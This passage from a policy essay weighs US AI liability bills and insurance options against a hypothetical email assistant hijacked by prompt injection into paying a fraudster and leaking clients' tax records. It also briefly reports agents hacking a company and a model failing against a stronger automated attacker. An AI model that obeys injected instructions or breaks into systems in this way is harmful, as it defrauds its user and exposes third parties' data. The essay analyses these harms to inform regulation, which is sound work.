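The bill also requires very little of deployers. A deployer would be liable only for substantially modifying the product or intentionally misusing it, and the accounting firm did neither when it let the assistant open the tax folder. The firm's clients could sue the vendor, but the bill would give the firm no new incentive to restrict the assistant's access, even though, on the earlier figures, a limit costing $4 would have saved $4.90 a year. That incentive would have to come from state negligence law, which the bill leaves in place where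 the two don't conflict.

The one exception is that the deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, so this could include a private person whose home assistant harmed a stranger.

Two other Senate proposals would create a duty of care. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government stop the release of dangerous models. A duty of care would cover careless deployers, whom the AI LEAD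 Act mostly leaves out, but the victim would have to prove what the company did wrong.

### Paying without having been careless

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Prompt injection raises this difficulty. On the earlier figures, a vendor that adds the $3 control has taken reasonable care, but its users still lose an average of $1.80 each per year.

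Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes moving that remaining loss to the company. She released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, so the usual defence to a negligence claim would disappear. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The accounting firm's clients are plainly third parties, but the owner and the private user fit that description less well because they are customers.

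Negligence already gives this vendor an incentive to add the $3 control, so strict liability would make a difference only for precautions that a court can't identify. A negligence claimant has to name the safeguard that the vendor left out, and she can name only those that outsiders know about. Under strict liability, the vendor pays for every hijacking, so it has a reason to look for safeguards that nobody has thought of yet. Its engineers are the people most likely to find them.

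The price would also reflect the risk. A vendor that pays $3 for the control and $1.80 for the remaining losses might charge $4.80 more a year, but the user would no longer carry a $9 risk. An assistant used by an accountant puts 400 clients' records at risk, so charging everyone the same price would make private users pay for the accountants' greater risk. The vendor could avoid this by basing the price on the kind of data each user connects.

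Strict liability for developers weakens the deployer's incentive to be careful, unless a court can still reduce the damages when the deployer configured the agent badly. The user would also still have to prove that the agent caused her loss, which a developer would dispute if she had clicked "allow".

Which company pays also matters. If "developer" in the CLAIM Act means only the company that trained the model, that company would be liable for the vendor's decision to let the same program read mail from strangers and pay bills. It could recover the cost from the vendor by contract, but only if the vendor could afford to pay.

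The best-developed text on strict liability would miss the invented case entirely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It applies only to catastrophic harm, defined as one of the following, in most cases counted over a single event or twelve months:

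- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

Losses would pass the last threshold only if more than 55,000 customers each lost $18,000 in the same year, and even then a court might not count stolen money as damage to property.

The model bill is severe on the developers it covers, which are those that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. If several of them contributed to a harmful model, each would be liable for the whole loss. They could not argue in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, or enforce contracts that make other companies cover their liability. The bill would exempt deployers, users and companies that build products on someone else's model, so a vendor would be liable under it only if it was also a frontier developer.

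*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence, and compares frontier AI with blasting and toxic chemicals. The argument about proof applies equally well to a stolen $18,000, but the comparison with blasting doesn't fit a bill-paying assistant, which seldom threatens grave harm.

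Ohm takes a middle position. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyberattack involving AI causes serious injury or death. His proposal would also not cover the loss of money or tax records.

The second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) has no such threshold. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. But each state's existing product liability law would still apply, so even if the model counted as a product, the user could lose her case unless the state changed its economic loss rule.

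### Reckless agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking statute, the CFAA, to companies whose agents break into computers. They want to close the gap exposed by the OpenAI case, where agents hacked a company but perhaps nobody intended them to.

The bill sets different liability conditions for companies that operate agents and those that develop them, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil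 claims, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

It is slightly unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. They "announced" it on 1 October, according to Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as introduced, but LaCasse wrote a day later of plans to introduce it.

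The bill would probably not cover the hypothetical case, because the assistant opened a folder the owner had let it open and paid from an account she had linked. The criminal may have committed a hacking offence, but to hold the vendor liable, a court would have to treat an email assistant as a hacking tool that the vendor had failed to restrain. Ohm suggests that consumers should be able to sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, but this proposal has the same limit.

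For actual break-ins, the test for holding developers liable is better designed than the test for operators. The developer test, "should have known," covers a company that ignored clear signs, whereas an operator that never asked what its agent could do might escape liability. The threat of prison would certainly get executives' attention, but it could also make them reluctant to record the risks they discover.

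### A safe harbour for following a standard

A safe harbour would protect vendors that follow an approved security standard from some or all claims. Ohio's version, in force since 2018, gives businesses with a recognised security programme a defence to certain tort claims over data breaches.

A standard would appeal to vendors because a small company could learn in advance what it had to do, instead of waiting for a jury to decide. A claimant would also have an easier case against a vendor that had ignored the standard, if the law treated that as proof of carelessness.

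The AI LEAD Act stops short of this by design. A product that breaks an applicable safety rule would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses, but compliance would only be evidence in the vendor's favour. Lanphear calls this "biased". It is lopsided, but a standard usually describes the least a company should do, and attackers can read it and plan around it.

Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection from one automated attacker but not from a stronger one, so a safe harbour based on a test score could protect a vendor whose defences no longer worked. A better standard would require fixed limits outside the model, such as a list of approved payees, because those don't depend on the model detecting an attack.

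Even a good safe harbour would leave the victim with her loss if the vendor complied and an attack still succeeded. The protection is easier to justify if someone else refunds her, or if it shields the vendor only from punitive damages and leaves her ordinary claim intact.

### Permissions and logs

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns organisations that deploy agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, drafted it after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to publish standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs, a continuously updated inventory of agents, and ways to verify what agents do and test their security.

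The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The bill creates no legal claim for victims, so it does not need to set out who could be sued or what defences they would have. Its backers include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell security products that deployers might buy to comply.

It could still help the accounting firm's clients. A court deciding what care the firm owed could look to the NIST standards, much as courts look to industry practice. A tamper-proof log would show which email the assistant had read before it sent the clients' records, but it would not have stopped the assistant from sending them. A limit on what the assistant may open and where it may send files would have stopped it. Axios doesn't list such a limit among the required subjects, but NIST could add one under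 its general instruction to cover secure deployment.

A binding duty could be short. For example, a law could forbid a business from letting an agent that reads outside mail send client records to an address the business has not approved. A firm of ten accountants could comply by changing one setting, if the vendor offered it. A continuous inventory of agents suits a bank better than a firm with one assistant.

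### Compulsory insurance

Britain can make motor insurers pay first because drivers must already have insurance. A legislature could create the same arrangement for agents by requiring every vendor to carry insurance that pays victims directly. The user would then only have to show that the assistant made a payment she didn't want.

It is better to insure vendors than users, because private users would often fail to buy cover and an insurer can't inspect the settings in millions of homes. An insurer that could measure a vendor's defences would also charge less for stronger ones. On the earlier figures, the control cuts the expected loss from $9 to $1.80, so a fair premium would fall by $7.20, more than twice what the control costs.

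Insurance is difficult because one email can hijack many customers' assistants at once. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 customers, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $18,000 in a year. The insurer expects 50 claims and $900,000 in losses. If the claims are independent, it will rarely receive more than 70 in a year. But if one email hijacks a tenth of the assistants in one night, the insurer owes $180 million, or 200 years of expected losses. It would have to hold capital against such a loss and charge for it, which helps explain why insurers have been writing exclusions for AI.

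The Future of Life Institute makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that the worst failures could cause losses too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. The group takes this as a reason to make developers liable, but a developer that can't insure the loss can pay only until it goes bankrupt, so liability for a $500 billion disaster gives it no more reason for caution than liability for one just large enough to bankrupt it. Very large losses therefore require some direct safety rules as well as liability.

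Ordinary thefts are more manageable. A law could cap the compulsory cover and make vendors share losses above the cap. Under a similar arrangement, American nuclear operators must buy the private insurance available, and all of them contribute to a common pool if losses from an accident at one plant exceed that insurance. A flat minimum premium would burden new vendors most, so the amount of cover should depend on how many accounts a vendor's agents can reach.

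### A duty to act in the user's interest

The *AI AGENT Act*, from the office of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, starts from the relationship between an AI agent and its user. It argues that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning with the kind of loyalty a lawyer or trustee owes a client.

DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal that would let people appoint "custodial user agents" to deal with large online platforms for them. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), take reasonable care of the user's data and keep real-time records that the user can see. In managing the user's affairs, the agent could not benefit itself at her expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm or depart from her directions. Warner released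 the draft on 29 June 2026, and Axios later reported that a Warner bill on vetting agent vendors had been introduced.

The invented payment was foreseeable in general terms, and the user had not directed it. But the draft covers an agent only when it deals with a platform that has at least 50 million American customers, so whether it applies here might depend on who runs her email. The FTC would enforce the draft and could remove the agent's provider from the register. Because the draft treats a violation like a breach of an FTC rule, the agency could probably also seek refunds, though it would be unlikely to bring a case for one customer.

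A duty of loyalty is well suited to an agent that steers its user towards a product because the seller has influenced it. But the email assistant's vendor gained nothing from the theft, and the user needed a competent assistant. The draft's requirement of reasonable security is therefore more relevant to her than its fiduciary language.

Warner addresses competition more directly than the other sponsors. Large platforms would have to admit rival companies' agents on fair terms, which should help small vendors and could prevent disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity. Opening platforms this way would also expose more agents to content from more strangers, so the security duties would have to work.

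### Protecting the user, or expecting more of her

The simplest protection for the user is a cap on her loss, as payment law already provides when a thief uses her card. Congress could extend the $50 limit expressly to payments that an outsider causes an agent to make. The user would not have to sue anyone or know anything about the software. But if the bank couldn't recover the refund from a careless vendor, the vendor would pay nothing, even though it is best able to prevent the theft. A cap on payment losses also wouldn't protect the clients' tax records.

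Immunity while the agent acts, modelled on Britain's user-in-charge rule, would protect the user from other people's claims and from prosecution, but it would not bring back the $18,000 she lost. It would also leave an honest shop to bear the $6,000 loss on the laptops. The accounting firm would be excused too, although only the firm could have kept the assistant out of the tax folder.

A third approach would give users a continuing duty to configure their agents with care. The duty would continue after setup because an update can give an agent new powers without the user noticing. A fair version would hold users responsible only for choices the vendor had clearly presented to them, such as a payment cap on the setup screen. Requiring users to search the menus after every update would mostly save vendors money.

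### The $18,000 under each option

The table shows who bears the private user's $18,000 loss under each option, assuming that the vendor left out the $3 control and can afford to pay, and that her bank refunds her only under the capped-loss option.

| Option | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | What someone must prove | Precaution rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tort law | User | Usually the user | The vendor's carelessness, and a way past the contract and the economic loss rule | Vendor's control, weakly |
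| AI LEAD Act | User | Vendor | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Vendor's control |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | User | Developer, if the draft covers customers | That the agent caused the loss | Any safeguard that costs less than it saves |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | **Misses the example** | User | – | None here |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | **Misses the example**: hacking only | User | – | None here |
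| Safe harbour | User | User if the vendor complied; otherwise as under existing law | Whether the vendor met the standard | Whatever the standard requires |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | User | User | Nothing new, as it creates no claim | Deployers' logs and inventories |
| Compulsory vendor insurance | Insurer | All the vendor's customers, through the price | That she did not want the payment | Whatever the insurer can measure |
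| AI AGENT Act (draft) | User | User, unless the FTC wins refunds | A breach of the provider's duties | Security and records |
| Capped loss | Bank, above $50 | Bank, or the vendor if the bank can recover from it | That an outsider caused the payment | The bank's fraud checks |
| User immunity | User | User | – | None here |
| Duty to configure with care | User | Depends on the claim against the vendor; she bears more if careless | Her carelessness, by the vendor | Payment caps |

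Only the capped loss and compulsory insurance would pay her before anyone argues about the software. Of the bills before Congress, the AI LEAD Act would put the most pressure on the vendor. The obvious combination is for the bank to refund her and then claim against the vendor as the maker of a defective product, but the Act as drafted may not allow this because the bank, like the accounting firm, is not an "individual".

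The AI LEAD Act, the CLAIM Act and insurance could all cover the clients' tax records, depending on how courts value the loss of privacy, but the capped loss would not. Only a duty on deployers would give the firm a new reason to protect those records.

### Innovation and China

President Trump and many Republicans oppose new rules because they fear losing to China. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Joni Ernst said of AI, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Senator Rick Scott made the same point repeatedly.

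In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin says companies should "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, the bill prescribes no particular steps, so companies could choose how to make their products safe. The bill's endorsers include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, who would gain work from it.

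For the email assistant, the objection looks weak. If a customer values automatic bill-paying at $60 a year, an extra $4.80 will not drive the product off the market, and a product that can't cover the losses from thefts made through it probably shouldn't pay bills. The objection is stronger for open-ended harms. The AI LEAD Act covers "reputational injury" and offensive "distortion of a person's behavior", and Lanphear reasonably asks how anyone would prove such distortion. A vendor can price the risk of stolen money much more easily than the risk of distorted behavior.

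Chinese competitors selling to Americans would legally owe the same damages as American vendors, but collecting from them could be hard. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American representative to receive lawsuits. This would let a case begin but would not ensure that the plaintiff could collect any damages.

### Open models with nobody to sue

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. If the private user had built her assistant from one and a hobbyist's free code, there might be no vendor with the money to pay compensation.

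More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers in a letter not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and improve transparency, 葉 reports. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the opposite effect is more likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips that run open ones. A ban is a much stronger measure than liability, but strict liability for everything that strangers do with a free model might have a similar effect.

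Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, a frontier developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, but only for five years. This would cover the large companies that publish such models, but not hobbyists.

The AI LEAD Act would allow a deployer to be held liable in place of a developer that can't pay. If the accounting firm chose a free assistant and lost its clients' records, the clients could recover from the firm. That seems fair for a business, which can decide whether the saving is worth the risk, but it would push cautious businesses towards large, solvent suppliers. It makes much less sense for someone using the assistant at home, and Congress could exempt private users without weakening the rest of the bill. A bank refund would protect a home user regardless of who wrote the software.

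### One national rule or fifty

Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. They argued that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains. Stan's September draft would also override state AI laws.

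The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would set a national minimum and let states go further. Lanphear notes that states have always handled product liability and that a uniform federal version appears unprecedented. Durbin and Hawley argue in the bill's findings that a federal framework would give companies more certainty. It would give them somewhat more, but a vendor selling in every state would still have to check each one for stricter rules.

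A single national rule would help small vendors most, because they can't afford lawyers in fifty states. But users have the most to lose if Congress removes the state rules before agreeing on a replacement. Tort law is mostly state law, so the White House's preference for existing liability requires Congress to keep that law in place. A broad override could remove California's AB 316, which stops companies from blaming the AI, and might also reach ordinary negligence claims. Trahan has backed one draft that would suspend some state laws and another that would create strict liability. The order in which Congress passed them would matter a good deal to anyone whose assistant was hijacked in between.
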